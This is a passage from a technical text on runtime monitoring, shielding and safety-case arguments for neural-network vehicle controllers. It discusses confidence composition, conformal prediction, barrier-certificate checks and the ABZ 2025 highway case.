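At every tolerance that Ishii tried, the car reached the waypoint in all windows that met the conditions. The proof alone doesn't guarantee this, because it shows only that a suitable sequence of accelerations exists, and Autoware might have chosen a different one. In AWSIM, the car missed the waypoint in about nine out of ten windows that violated a later condition.

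Ishii concludes that Autoware reaches its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 m in position and 0.8 m/s in speed. These are the tolerances at which the conditions best matched the outcomes, though some windows still fell outside them. With a position tolerance of 0.05 m, the share of AWSIM windows that met every condition and reached the waypoint fell to 43.7%. The percentages exclude 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM that produced no recording because planning or control failed.

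Ishii derived the conditions by hand instead of generating them with ModelPlex, and checked them after the simulated drives had ended. Ishii says the checks are light enough to run while driving, but leaves using them to trigger a response to future work. The study therefore shows how often a practical controller stays within a verified model, but not whether an alarm would come in time for a response.

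### Estimating assumptions that the car can't observe

A formula over measured values can't check an assumption about something the car doesn't measure, such as tyre grip before braking. For these assumptions, Ruchkin and colleagues estimate the probability that the assumption holds, given the observations so far. They call this estimate confidence. Their method, confidence composition, has three steps:

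1. Verify the system under explicit assumptions, and record which combination of them is sufficient for safety.
2. Build a monitor for each assumption and calibrate it. When a calibrated monitor outputs 0.9, the assumption holds in about 90% of cases.
3. Combine the outputs into a single confidence that the proof applies.

Monitors' raw outputs are often badly calibrated. Ruchkin and colleagues correct them with a two-parameter formula, which they fit to recorded cases where they know whether the assumption held. Engineers can calibrate each monitor on its own recordings, so they don't need data from all the monitors running together.

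Suppose one monitor on the follower gives a confidence of 0.95 that the tyres have enough grip, and another gives 0.90 that the gap error is within its limit. The proof needs both assumptions, so the combined confidence is:

0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855

Multiplying is justified if both monitors are well calibrated, the assumptions fail independently, and neither monitor's output contains extra information about the other assumption. Rain can violate these conditions because it makes the road slippery and obscures the camera's view. A drop in confidence in the gap is then also evidence of poor grip, which the 0.95 doesn't take into account, so the true probability that both assumptions hold may be well below 0.855.

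A shared cause of failure can be even more misleading when sensors are redundant. If the same two values described two distance sensors, and either one were enough, assuming independence would give a confidence of 1 − 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.995. The confidence would be higher if the weaker sensor worked whenever the other failed, but it could be as low as 0.95 if fog disabled both together.

Calibration errors reduce the guarantee further. Ruchkin and colleagues prove a lower bound that depends only on the product and on each monitor's largest calibration error. For a product of 0.855 and errors of up to 0.05, the bound is (0.855 − 0.05)², or about 0.65.

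They tested the method on Mountain Car, the hill-climbing toy problem described earlier, and on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. In each system, one monitor checked whether the vehicle's state was in the verified range, and another checked whether its recent motion matched the model. The state monitor for Mountain Car also had to estimate the sensor noise. In the underwater runs, one of the vehicle's fins had a 33% chance of jamming, which violated the assumption about its motion.

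The researchers scored each monitor on how well it separated safe cases from unsafe ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. On Mountain Car, the product scored 0.78, compared with 0.70 and 0.67 for the individual monitors. For the underwater vehicle, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.80 and 0.66, so combining the monitors was only slightly better than using the better one alone.

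The combined values were not accurate enough to be the sole basis for deciding whether to keep driving. On average, they differed from the observed frequency of safe outcomes by 13 percentage points for Mountain Car and 11 for the underwater vehicle. For outputs in the least favourable range, the estimates were about 18 points too high in both studies. Calibrating more cautiously removed these overestimates for the underwater vehicle but increased the average error to 31 points. It barely changed the largest overestimate for Mountain Car. Ruchkin and colleagues suggest using such monitors for early warning, not for the final decision about safety.

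The results also depend on how often a failed assumption leads to an unsafe outcome. When the assumptions failed, Mountain Car still reached its goal in 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed safe in 6%. On the road, a failed assumption would usually do no harm. A car following another on ice crashes only if the car ahead brakes hard, which is rare on any given drive. The confidence that the proof applies could therefore be far lower than the probability of a safe drive. A car that stopped whenever this confidence fell would make many needless stops.

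### Predicting a violation

Some monitors predict whether the safety property will fail, without checking the assumptions separately. In their work on runtime verification, Lindemann and colleagues train a neural network on recorded runs to predict what will happen next, and use conformal prediction to allow for the network's errors.

For the two cars, the network could predict the smallest gap over the next 5 s. Suppose calibration gives a 95% bound of 4 m on how much the network overestimates this gap. If the network predicts 6 m, subtracting 4 m leaves a margin of 2 m, and the run passes the check. A prediction of 3 m would trigger an alarm.

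This is the direct method. The indirect method bounds the error in each predicted future state and then calculates the worst outcome within those bounds. It can show which part of a complicated requirement is likely to fail, but it tends to be more conservative and needs more data because it divides the allowed failure probability among the predicted steps.

Lindemann and colleagues tested both methods on a simulated F-16, predicting whether its altitude would stay above 750 m for the next 2 s. The direct method's error bound held in 96 of 100 test flights, and every flight that passed the check stayed above the limit. They also tested two neural lane-keeping controllers on a long left turn in the driving simulator CARLA. They used only the direct method there because they had just 200 calibration drives. Its error bound held in 95 of 100 drives for each controller. In one drive that passed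 the check, the car then strayed too far from the centre of the lane.

The guarantee covers all runs together, not the dangerous ones alone. With a 95% target, at most 5% of all runs pass the check and then fail. If only 2% of runs fail in total, a monitor could miss every one of them and still meet this target. The guarantee applies to a single prediction made at one chosen moment, so a car that makes ten predictions a second would have to divide the 5% among them. Like other conformal bounds, it requires new runs to resemble the calibration runs.

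### Checking a learned certificate ahead of the vehicle

Verifying a learned barrier certificate over the whole state space may take too long. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* instead proposes checking the certificate during operation, and only in the region the vehicle could soon enter.

At each step, the monitor computes a region containing every state the vehicle could reach within a chosen lookahead time. This requires a model of the vehicle and the range of possible commands, but not the controller. If the region contains no unsafe states, the vehicle keeps driving. Otherwise, the monitor searches between the current state and an unsafe one for the edge of the certified set, where the certificate is zero.

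The certificate is a ReLU network, so it is linear on each piece of the state space where the same neurons are active. The monitor can therefore check its conditions on each piece by solving linear inequalities. It then moves to neighbouring pieces, where one neuron has switched on or off, until it has covered the part of the edge inside the region. If any check fails, the backup takes over while the vehicle is still inside the certified set.

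For this to work, each check must finish before the next measurement, and the lookahead must cover the time needed for a safe response plus two measurement periods. A follower that needs 5 s to stop and measures its state every 0.1 s would need a lookahead of 5.2 s.

The researchers tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another satellite, a task with six state variables and a command every 0.1 s. The checks took less than 16 ms per step on average, even with a 20 s lookahead. One certificate had 8 layers of 16 neurons, and a tool that tried to verify it in full hadn't finished after two hours. The monitor found violations of this certificate's conditions during operation. A larger certificate, with 16 layers, was already known to be invalid. The monitor detected this in 5 of 323 runs with a 4 s lookahead and in 181 with a 20 s lookahead.

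An average of 16 ms doesn't prove that every check will meet its deadline. The researchers note that checks may take longer near the edge of the certified set, where the monitor has many pieces to check, and that the backup may then have too little time to react. The check also relies on the vehicle model, so a car would still need a separate monitor for tyre grip.

### Accumulating evidence against a certificate

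Random disturbances make some certificates harder to check from observations. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) considers a certificate B that is never negative and is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set. Lower values of B are safer, unlike with the barrier function h used earlier. The condition to test is that B does not rise on average from one step to the next. If this holds, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is no greater than the starting value of B. A vehicle that starts at B = 0.1 then stays safe with a probability of at least 90%.

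A single rise in B doesn't violate this condition, because B may rise by chance. Repeated rises are evidence that the certificate is wrong or that conditions have changed since training. Cao and colleagues measure this evidence with a number that starts at 1. After each step, the monitor multiplies it by:

1 + λδ

Here δ is the change in B, and λ is a betting fraction chosen before the step. The calculation is like tracking the money of a gambler who bets that B will rise. If the certificate is valid, the bet is fair or unfavourable, so the probability that the gambler ever turns one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. An alarm level of 20 therefore limits the probability of a false alarm to 5%.

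This limit holds even though the monitor checks the evidence after every step, whereas the failure-counting bounds described earlier require fixing the number of runs in advance.

Suppose B rises by 0.05 at every step and the betting fraction is 4. Each step multiplies the evidence by 1 + 4 × 0.05, or 1.2. After 16 steps the evidence is 1.2¹⁶, about 18.5, and after 17 steps it is about 22.2, which triggers the alarm.

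The alarm may still come too late. If B starts at 0.1, it reaches 0.95 by step 17, close to the value at which the vehicle may be outside the safe set. At ten steps a second, a car travelling at 25 m/s would have covered more than 42 m by then.

The betting fraction of 4 also relies on B never falling by more than 0.25 in one step, because a larger fall would make the evidence negative. Cao and colleagues don't assume such a limit and instead cap the betting fraction at 1/B, which is safe because B can't fall below zero. In the example, this cap takes effect once B exceeds 0.25. The evidence would then reach only about 7 by the time B reached 1, so the monitor would not raise an alarm before the vehicle might have left the safe set.

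### False, missed and late alarms

A false alarm is one the monitor raises while the certificate is valid. A missed alarm occurs when the certificate is invalid but the monitor doesn't react, and a late alarm leaves the backup too little time. The 5% limit applies only to false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it.

Lowering the rate of false alarms usually makes missed and late alarms more likely. A 5% limit per drive still allows an average of up to 50 false alarms in 1,000 drives. To keep the probability of any false alarm in those drives below 5%, engineers could raise the alarm level from 20 to 20,000. At a factor of 1.2 per step, the alarm would then sound after 55 steps instead of 17.

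In Cao and colleagues' experiments, the monitor sometimes raised an alarm late or not at all. They tested a robot arm controlled by a large neural network that takes images and written instructions as input. They introduced faults such as rotating the movement commands or pushing the hand with a constant force, and the arm stopped whenever the monitor raised an alarm. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs without these stops and in 19 with them. In some runs, it left within 35 to 39 steps, before the monitor had gathered enough evidence.

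For these results, the researchers lowered the alarm level at the beginning of each run so that early alarms would trigger more easily. This raised the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10% to about 27%, although none of the runs without faults triggered one. A constant alarm level kept the limit at 10% but gave less protection, and the arm left the workspace in 40 runs.

The monitor may also raise no alarm when a vehicle leaves the safe set under a valid certificate. A starting value of 0.1, for example, allows this in up to 10% of runs. Cao and colleagues don't count these runs as missed alarms, because their monitor tests the certificate and doesn't predict whether a particular run will become unsafe. A car would need another monitor for that, such as one that checks the gap directly.

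### Choosing a response

Only some alarms call for emergency braking. If confidence in the tyre grip falls while the follower is 80 m behind the leader, the follower can switch to a guaranteed braking rate of 3 m/s² and keep at least 70 m between midpoints. At 32 m, it has to drop back gently and remains at risk until it is far enough back. If the leader is already braking harder than the model allows, the follower has to brake as hard as it can immediately.

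The response to an alarm must not depend on the assumption that has just failed. For example, after an alarm about the measured gap, the car shouldn't use that measurement to decide when it is safe to return control to the network.

The table applies the monitors to the two cars. The certificate rows apply only if the follower relies on a learned certificate. The prediction row covers the outcome itself and the assumption the prediction depends on.

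| Assumption | Observable signal | Monitor | Guarantee | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network issues only permitted commands | Proposed acceleration, gap and both speeds | Controller monitor | Blocks every forbidden command, if the measurements are within their error limits | Brake instead |
| Commands take effect within the reaction time T | Command times and the brakes' response | Model monitor | Detects overruns that exceed the timing error | Start the backup |
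| The leader brakes no harder than 8 m/s² | Change in the leader's speed | Model monitor | Detects violations larger than the sensor error, but only after they begin | Brake as hard as possible |
| The tyres have enough grip | Temperature, rain and wheel slip | Calibrated confidence monitor | An estimated probability, whose accuracy depends on the calibration | Slow down and use a lower braking rate |
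| The gap error is within its limit | Disagreement between sensors | Calibrated confidence monitor | An estimated probability, whose accuracy depends on the calibration | Allow for a larger error and drop back |
| The drive resembles the calibration runs, so the predicted gap is reliable | Recent gaps and speeds | Conformal prediction | At most 5% of all runs pass a single check and then fail | Slow down early |
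| The learned certificate is valid in the states ahead | Current state and range of possible commands | Local certificate check | Finds every violation within the lookahead, if the model is correct and the check finishes on time | Start the backup inside the certified set |
| The certificate's value doesn't rise on average | Certificate value at each step | Sequential test | At most 5% false alarms per drive, with no limit on missed or late alarms | Start the backup and keep the data for retraining |

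## A worked case in which one proof verifies, monitors and shields a highway controller

The same proof can provide both the following-distance condition and the controller monitor for the two cars. Prebet and colleagues used it to check neural networks in advance and to shield them in simulated driving. The model was proved safe, but neither of the networks they trained passed verification.

The problem came from the 2025 ABZ conference on formal methods, which asked participants to make a simulated car safe on a highway. The organisers supplied a written specification, a configuration of the simulator highway-env and several trained driving networks. In the single-lane version, a network reads the positions and speeds of its own car and up to four others, then chooses to brake, idle (keep its speed) or accelerate.

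### From the model to the network

The following-distance condition comes from a model with two cars in one lane. The researchers also proved safety when the autonomous car is in front, where the danger is a car approaching from behind and the fallback is to accelerate. This proof reuses the braking argument by describing both cars from the viewpoint of an observer moving at the speed limit. To that observer, a slower car seems to roll backwards, and speeding up to the limit looks like braking to a halt. Neither proof covers a car with others both in front and behind, where the two fallbacks conflict.

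Once the researchers had written the proof steps, KeYmaera X checked each case in less than 40 s. In the rest of the study, the network drives the rear car.

The controller in the model picks any acceleration and brakes instead if that choice is unsafe. A network, by contrast, outputs one score per action, and the car carries out the highest-scoring action. The researchers therefore wrote a version of the model with three scores and proved that its cars can move only in ways the original model allows. This relation, called refinement, means that the original safety proof also covers the new version.

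### One formula with three uses

ModelPlex, the monitor generator, turned the new version into a formula that distinguishes safe actions from unsafe ones. While the cars satisfy the invariant, the formula always allows braking. It allows idling or accelerating only if the distance between the cars covers what that action would use up before the next decision.

A method called VerSAILLE uses the formula to verify the whole network before it drives. It checks whether the invariant contains any state in which the network's highest-scoring action is unsafe. If there is none, the modelled cars never collide, however long the trip, and the network needs no monitor to stay safe. Most network verifiers can't do this check because the formula contains squared speeds and many alternative conditions. The same research group built NCubeV to handle both. It can also list every region of counterexamples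 instead of stopping at the first.

The full formula mentions a clock and the cars' current accelerations, which the network doesn't receive. The researchers proved that a shorter formula without them is equivalent, provided that the surrounding software resets the clock correctly and turns each action into the right acceleration. The networks that the organisers supplied violated the acceleration condition.

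VeriPhy uses the formula as a runtime monitor. It checks each action the network chooses, and a backup controller brakes if the action is unsafe. Justified Speculative Control (JSC) uses the formula as a shield, which removes the unsafe actions and picks the highest-scoring one that remains. Suppose the two cars of the running example travel at 25 m/s with 31.5 m between their midpoints. In this state, the follower may idle but not accelerate. If the network ranks accelerating first, idling second and braking last, VeriPhy brakes, while JSC idles. Both actions are safe, but JSC stays closer to what the network was trained to do.

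### A network that never crashed in ordinary traffic

The researchers first trained a network with two layers of 256 neurons. They tested it in 1,000 runs with the simulator's ordinary traffic and 1,000 in which the lead car made an emergency stop and the follower could brake only at its guaranteed rate. Every run began in a state from which braking could prevent a crash. The table combines figures from the published paper and from Prebet and colleagues' conference slides. The reward is the score the network learned to maximise.

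| Traffic | Network alone | With VeriPhy | With JSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Reward 17.63, no crashes | Reward 16.72, no crashes | Reward 17.63, no crashes |
| Emergency stop | Reward 5.44, 99.6% crashed | Reward 16.47, no crashes | Reward 16.47, no crashes |

In ordinary traffic, the monitor reduced the reward by about 5% and the shield did not reduce it, possibly because a car already at the speed limit loses no speed by idling instead of accelerating, but slows down if the monitor makes it brake. JSC idled in 6.3% of time steps, while VeriPhy never did.

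In 3.6 hours, NCubeV searched all states with two cars and found 14,917 regions in which the network chooses an unsafe action. The ordinary runs alone would have made the network look safe, because by the 3/n rule, 1,000 runs without a crash support a crash probability below 0.3% for runs of that kind.

An unsafe action doesn't always lead to a crash, because the network may brake at its next decision or the lead car may never brake hard. To find actual crashes, the researchers simulated driving from representative states in these regions. They found 538 crashes in ordinary traffic, all of which braking would have prevented, and 3,593 when the lead car made an emergency stop.

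### A better-trained network that still failed verification

To include more emergencies in training, the researchers then began 80% of the runs inside the invariant and gave the car in front a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop at each decision. They also reduced the network to two layers of 16 neurons, because the time NCubeV needs to list all counterexamples grows exponentially with network size. To simplify the task, they assumed that the car always brakes at exactly 5 m/s².

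This smaller network had no crashes in 1,000 emergency-stop runs, with an average reward of 16.08. The larger one crashed in 996, but its test was harder because the specification allows the guaranteed braking to be weaker than the maximum.

NCubeV checked the smaller network with two to five cars on the road. In 1.9 hours, it found 11,059 regions of counterexamples. Simulations from these regions produced 4,852 crashes in ordinary traffic and 8,713 when the lead car made an emergency stop.

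The two checks covered different numbers of cars and made different assumptions about braking, so the region counts don't show that the smaller network is about a quarter safer. Regions can also differ greatly in size, so their number doesn't measure how much of the invariant is unsafe.

### Why the clean runs and the counterexamples agree

The 1,000 clean runs and the thousands of crashes started from different states. For the clean runs, the simulator placed the cars at random, and the researchers kept only starting states inside the invariant. NCubeV searched the entire invariant, including states that the simulator almost never produces.

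For example, suppose a follower at 30 m/s is 85.5 m behind a leader at 10 m/s, measured between midpoints. If both brake at 5 m/s², the follower needs 90 m to stop and the leader needs 10 m. They stop 5.5 m apart, which leaves half a metre between two 5 m cars. The state is therefore in the invariant, but the follower has to brake at once and keep braking. If the simulator starts only one run in 100,000 in such states, 1,000 random runs will probably include none of them. A network that fails in every such state could still have a crash rate far below 0.3%.

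The crashes in simulations from the counterexamples don't give a crash rate either, because those simulations start only from states that NCubeV found to be unsafe. This network might never enter some of those states from an ordinary start, but a developer can't dismiss them for that reason alone, since a car that cuts in may create one. The random runs are better suited to estimating the risk in ordinary traffic.

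The counterexamples show that, without a monitor, the network is not safe throughout the invariant. With VeriPhy or JSC in place, the network's unsafe choices trigger interventions, provided the car and its surroundings behave as the model describes.

### Errors outside the network

The simulator often didn't behave as the model describes. Prebet and colleagues found that the supplied networks don't control the acceleration directly. Their "brake" action lowers a target speed by 5 m/s, and a separate controller adjusts the car's speed towards that target. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s with a target of 20 m/s, "brake" lowers the target to 15 m/s and the car speeds up. Likewise, "accelerate" can slow the car.

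No property of the network could fix this, because the network may choose "brake" exactly when it should. The researchers switched the simulator to direct braking and acceleration and trained their own networks. They warn that this setting is also easy to get wrong. It takes a minimum and a maximum acceleration, but if given a list of actions, it uses only the first two values, so a list of −5, 0 and 5 would produce a car that can't accelerate.

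The simulated traffic was also too gentle. Its cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which researchers developed to study congestion, and they rarely brake hard, so the larger network had little chance during training to learn how to respond to an emergency stop. It also learned to rely on full braking power, although the specification allows for weaker brakes. The researchers suspect that the simulator's narrow choice of starting states made these problems worse.

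Some crashes came from the simulator's arithmetic. In simulations that started from the smaller network's counterexamples, the researchers replaced the network's actions with emergency braking. The follower still crashed in 181 cases in ordinary traffic and 40 with a braking leader, although the proof rules out such crashes. The simulator moves the cars in small time steps using Euler approximation. In its simplest form, this method holds a car's speed constant during each step and updates it only at the end, so a braking car travels slightly too far.

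In the example above, with ten steps a second, the follower would stop after 91.5 m instead of 90 and the leader after 10.5 m instead of 10. They would end up 4.5 m apart, which counts as a collision between 5 m cars. With 100 steps a second, they would end up 5.4 m apart and the collision would disappear. Prebet and colleagues observed the same effect with smaller steps, but almost all the crashes that the network itself had caused remained, so coarse time steps don't explain its failures.

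These differences also required changes to JSC's shield, which normally restricts the network's actions only while a check confirms that the surroundings behave as the model predicts. In this simulator, that check would have switched the shield off in most states, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler check that the current state is in the invariant. They also widened the permitted speeds because the simulator sometimes exceeded them. The proof therefore doesn't fully cover these runs, though the absence of crashes with JSC is good experimental evidence.

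Prebet and colleagues conclude that highway-env, as supplied, is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. They treated the specification as correct and the simulator as wrong, but acknowledge that this won't always be right. If a real car's "brake" command changes a target speed, the developer has to model that behaviour and repeat the proof.

### Limits of the guarantee

The proof covers one straight lane, so it doesn't apply to lane changes or to another car cutting in. It also assumes that the network and the monitor receive the exact distance and speeds. A real car would need the allowance for sensor error described earlier, in both the formula and the check of the network.

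The check with up to five cars assumes that each car, starting with the leader, is slower than the one in front of it. The leader can therefore avoid hitting the car ahead and coming to an abrupt stop. This assumption excludes traffic that is slowing down ahead, where the cars further along are slower than the leader. NCubeV did not check the network in those states, even though the leader is most likely to brake hard in them.

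VeriPhy can generate an executable monitor with a proof that its code and arithmetic match the formula. For the experiments, the researchers instead wrote a Python monitor without that proof, so a programming or rounding error could make it accept an unsafe action. A car maker could avoid this gap by using the full VeriPhy process, but would still depend on the braking hardware to carry out the monitor's command.

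### Other treatments of the highway case

Fabian Vu, who co-wrote the ABZ case, had already built a shield for highway-env with ProB, a tool that runs and checks formal models. *Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) describes tests on a three-lane road, a harder setting than the single lane above. Like JSC, the shield gives the network a list of permitted actions, and the network picks the one it rates highest.

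The shield's rules, which Vu wrote by hand, forbid accelerating when the gap to the car in front is below 40 m and idling when it is below 30 m. In 1,000 runs of up to 60 s, the shield raised the share of runs without a collision from 45.4% to 91.8%. For a network trained with a higher penalty for collisions, the share rose from 78.5% to 97.4%. The shield alone therefore improved safety more than the higher penalty alone, and using both worked best.

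Almost all the remaining crashes of the second network happened when it chose to slow down but was already at its minimum speed of 20 m/s, while the car in front was even slower. No permitted action can prevent such a crash if avoiding it requires driving below the minimum speed. The rules' fixed distances are another weakness. If the follower drives at 30 m/s, the leader at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 5 m/s², the follower needs a gap of more than 50 m even if it is already braking. Vu's rule would still let it idle at a gap of 31 m. Vu presents the rules as a demonstration, not as a proven shield, and also reports that a shield based on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) improves safety.

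Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, used RSS distances from the start. Their program works with the supplied networks and replaces any action that breaks a rule. In the single-lane version, it brakes if the gap is no longer than the RSS distance. An optional rule makes the car accelerate when the gap is much longer.

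The cars crashed in 210 of 400 runs without this program and in one of 800 with it. Most of this improvement came from networks that the organisers had deliberately trained to crash, which crashed in all 200 of their unprotected runs. The ordinary networks crashed in only 10 of their 200 unprotected runs, all on the three-lane road. The one crash with the program active also happened there, when the car could observe only its four nearest neighbours ahead and detected a car in its own lane too late. Doubling the number of decisions to two per second eliminated crashes in the protected runs, including 50 extra runs of the case in which that crash had occurred.

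Safety alone was a poor measure of these rules. The ordinary single-lane network had no crashes even without the program. At one decision per second, it covered an average of 0.97 km in 100 s. The most cautious rule, which always assumes top speed and a stationary leader, cut this to about 80 m. The network tended to stop once it could no longer see a car ahead, and nothing then triggered the rule. Adding the acceleration rule to the normal RSS distance raised the average to 1.44 km, again without a crash.

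Bombarda and colleagues also used a model checker to prove that their program follows its rules, for example that it commands braking whenever the gap is too short. This doesn't prove that the cars avoid collisions, because the checked properties don't cover how the cars respond.

In *Enhancing Decision-making Safety in AD Through Online Model Checking*, Tran, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) instead search for danger during the drive. Their shield requires that the time to collision with any other vehicle never fall below 2 s. At each decision, it takes the network's actions in order of preference, explores what could follow each one in a formal model up to a limited depth, and accepts the first for which it finds no violation. They report that the shield effectively prevented collisions on one-lane and three-lane roads with little loss of efficiency.

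A limited search can accept a state from which a crash is already unavoidable. A car travelling at 25 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 62.5 m to stop, so it would hit a stationary car 55 m ahead, even though the 2.2 s gap satisfies the rule. The invariant in the KeYmaera X proof excludes such states.

| Treatment | What it guarantees | Effort | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prebet and colleagues, KeYmaera X | No collisions in the one-lane model, for any length of trip, if every action satisfies the formula | Proofs for the model, then hours of computing for each network | No crashes with monitor or shield in 1,000 emergency-stop runs each |
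| Vu, ProB | Only permitted actions reach the car, with no proof that they are safe | Hand-written distances for each action | Up to 97.4% of three-lane runs without a collision |
| Bombarda and colleagues, Asmeta | The program follows its stated rules | A few short rules and a model check | 1 crash in 800 runs on one or three lanes |
| Tran and colleagues, online model checking | No rule violation in the model within the search depth | A formal model and a search at every decision | Collisions prevented in the reported tests |

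We can't rank the methods by these results, because the studies used different roads, networks and traffic. The guarantees are easier to compare, and only the KeYmaera X study proves that the modelled cars never collide.

That proof could also support the simple program of Bombarda and colleagues on a single lane. They already calculate the RSS distance by assuming that the car accelerates as hard as it can until its next decision. When the gap is longer than this distance, the KeYmaera X formula allows all three actions. Otherwise the program brakes, which the formula always allows inside the invariant. Someone would still have to show that the program's "slower" command makes the car brake at the guaranteed rate, which the target-speed setting of the supplied networks doesn't ensure.

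## Arguing from verification results to a safety claim for the vehicle

The KeYmaera X proof is about modelled cars in one lane, but a regulator has to decide about real cars. The developer therefore needs an argument from the model to real cars, which is set out in a safety case made up of claims, evidence and reasoning. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the gap error stays below 1 m". The evidence may be a proof, a test result or a record from the road, and the reasoning explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

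HORIBA MIRA (2023), an engineering consultancy, proposed that developers submit a safety case report to the regulator. This would leave developers free to choose their assurance methods. The report would define the vehicles and their operation and contain evidence from safety analysis, testing and the company's safety management. Developers would also have to argue in the report that the evidence as a whole is complete enough to support the claims.

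Proofs, statistical bounds and monitors support different kinds of claim. A proof supports the claim that the cars never touch if the assumptions hold. A statistical bound can support a claim about how often the assumptions hold. A monitor supports the claim that the car will detect a failed assumption in time, and its recordings later show whether the estimates of how often the assumptions hold were right.

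### One argument for the following car

Suppose the developer's top claim is that the follower touches the leader in at most one in ten million encounters. An encounter is an event in which the leader brakes ahead of the follower on a motorway within the operational design domain. The table divides the top claim into five smaller claims. The numbers are illustrative.

| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
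|---|---|---|
| Controller: in every recoverable state, the network issues only commands that the following-distance condition permits | A proof over all such gaps and speeds, with an allowance for sensor error | The verifier may have a bug, or the car may run a different version of the network |
| Monitor: it blocks every forbidden command in time | A formula generated from the verified model, and timing tests | It uses the same measured gap as the network, and the tests may have missed the slowest case |
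| Backup: braking at 5 m/s² from any recoverable state prevents contact | A proof about the vehicle model, and brake tests | The model may leave out something that matters, such as a delay in the brakes |
| Assumptions: at least one of them fails in no more than one in 10,000 encounters | Recorded drives and calibration runs | Conditions may have changed since the recordings |
| Failed assumptions: when one fails, the cars touch in no more than one in 1,000 cases | Random runs with failed assumptions, with the assumption monitors switched on | The simulated failures may be milder than real ones |

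If the backup claim is true, and either the controller claim or the monitor claim is also true, contact can happen only in an encounter where an assumption fails. Multiplying the last two rows gives 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million. This multiplication doesn't require independence, because the second number refers only to encounters where an assumption fails.

By the 3/n rule, the developer needs about 30,000 recorded encounters in which every assumption held and about 3,000 clean runs in which an assumption failed to support the two numbers. That is far fewer than the 30 million clean runs needed without a proof. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the developer can claim only 90% confidence that both hold.

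Cut-ins don't fit into this argument because they happen far more often than once in 10,000 encounters. They need a separate branch with its own evidence. According to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026), NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation in May 2026 into crashes of cars driven by the developer Avride's software. NHTSA questioned the software's competence in situations that included responding to vehicles entering the lane ahead.

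The top claim also does not account for the car behind, so a safety case for the whole vehicle would need further claims about needless braking, steering, pedestrians and much else.

Doubt about the argument itself can matter more than any number in it. Suppose a reviewer sees a 1% chance that the backup proof rests on a wrong vehicle model, and that the cars would then touch in one in 10,000 encounters. The overall probability of contact is:

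0.99 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/10,000 ≈ 1.1 in a million

This is eleven times the claimed figure, and almost all of it comes from the 1% doubt. Brake tests on a real car, or a second vehicle model built by other engineers, might reduce that doubt, but more simulated encounters with the current model would not.

Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, give a similar account of automated emergency braking. They state its safety as an invariant: if braking begins in a known safe set of states, the car must remain in that set. They list reasons to doubt that anyone can identify such a set for an open road, including unforeseen conditions, noisy sensors and networks that react strongly to small changes in their inputs. They suggest making the argument "as certain/confident as reasonably possible", by analogy with the rule of reducing risk as far as is reasonable. This seems right as an aim, but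 it gives reviewers no criterion for deciding when the argument is certain enough.

Few published examples combine all these kinds of evidence. Farrell and colleagues describe one, but it is for an underwater vehicle that follows pipes, not a road vehicle. Its developers verified parts of the closed loop and the networks that interpret the vehicle's sonar images, and they added runtime monitors. They set out the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a diagram format in which each goal branches into smaller goals and finally into evidence. Farrell and colleagues still consider the assurance of autonomous systems an unresolved problem.

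### When the controller and the monitor fail together

When the controller is a large neural network that processes camera images, the developer usually has no proof that it is safe and may have only test results for the monitor. Multiplying their failure rates gives the rate of undetected errors only if the two fail independently. Suppose the controller makes a dangerous error in one of every 10,000 demands, where a demand is a situation that calls for a safe response. Suppose also that the monitor misses one in 1,000 unsafe commands that engineers insert at random moments. If the failures are independent, the controller makes a dangerous error that the monitor misses in one of every ten million demands.

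Now suppose that glare from a low sun affects the camera in one in 200 demands. The monitor misses one in five unsafe commands during glare and none at other times, which gives the same overall miss rate of one in 1,000. But glare also makes the controller err more often, and half of its errors happen then. The monitor misses a fifth of that half, or one in ten of all the controller's errors. The combined rate is therefore 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000, which is a hundred times the rate from the first calculation.

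This happens when both components are more likely to fail in the same situations, even if they share no code. It also doesn't require their failures to be linked within each lighting condition. In the example, they fail independently within glare and within normal light.

Without evidence about shared causes of failure, the calculation should not assume that the monitor reduces the combined failure rate. The monitor's misses are ten times as common as the controller's errors, so it could miss every one of those errors. The combined rate would then be one in 10,000, the same as with no monitor.

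A safety case should use the share of the controller's own errors that the monitor misses. To show that this share is below one in 1,000, the monitor must catch every error in a sample of about 3,000. If the controller makes one error per 10,000 demands, collecting that sample takes about 30 million demands, the same number needed to show by testing the complete car that its failure rate is below one in ten million.

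Engineers can save effort by inserting artificial errors, but they must then argue that these resemble real ones. They can also assume a limit on the dependence between errors. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye do this in their argument for redundant sensing, where they allow the joint error rate to exceed the product of the separate rates by up to a constant factor. Engineers would have to justify a factor of at least 100 in the glare example.

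A proof helps more here than a better test. If engineers have proved that the monitor blocks every forbidden command when the error in the measured gap is within its limit, the monitor can miss one only when the error exceeds that limit. The developer can then focus on estimating how often this happens when the controller errs. Giving the monitor a different type of sensor from the controller's should make it less frequent, unless something like heavy spray degrades both sensors.

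### How training can weaken a monitor

The share of errors that a monitor catches can also change when only the controller changes. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, looked for this effect in the driving simulator CARLA. Their controller was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, and they saved five versions of it during training. Their monitor, which contained no neural network, used LiDAR to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead and braked when the car came too close to stop.

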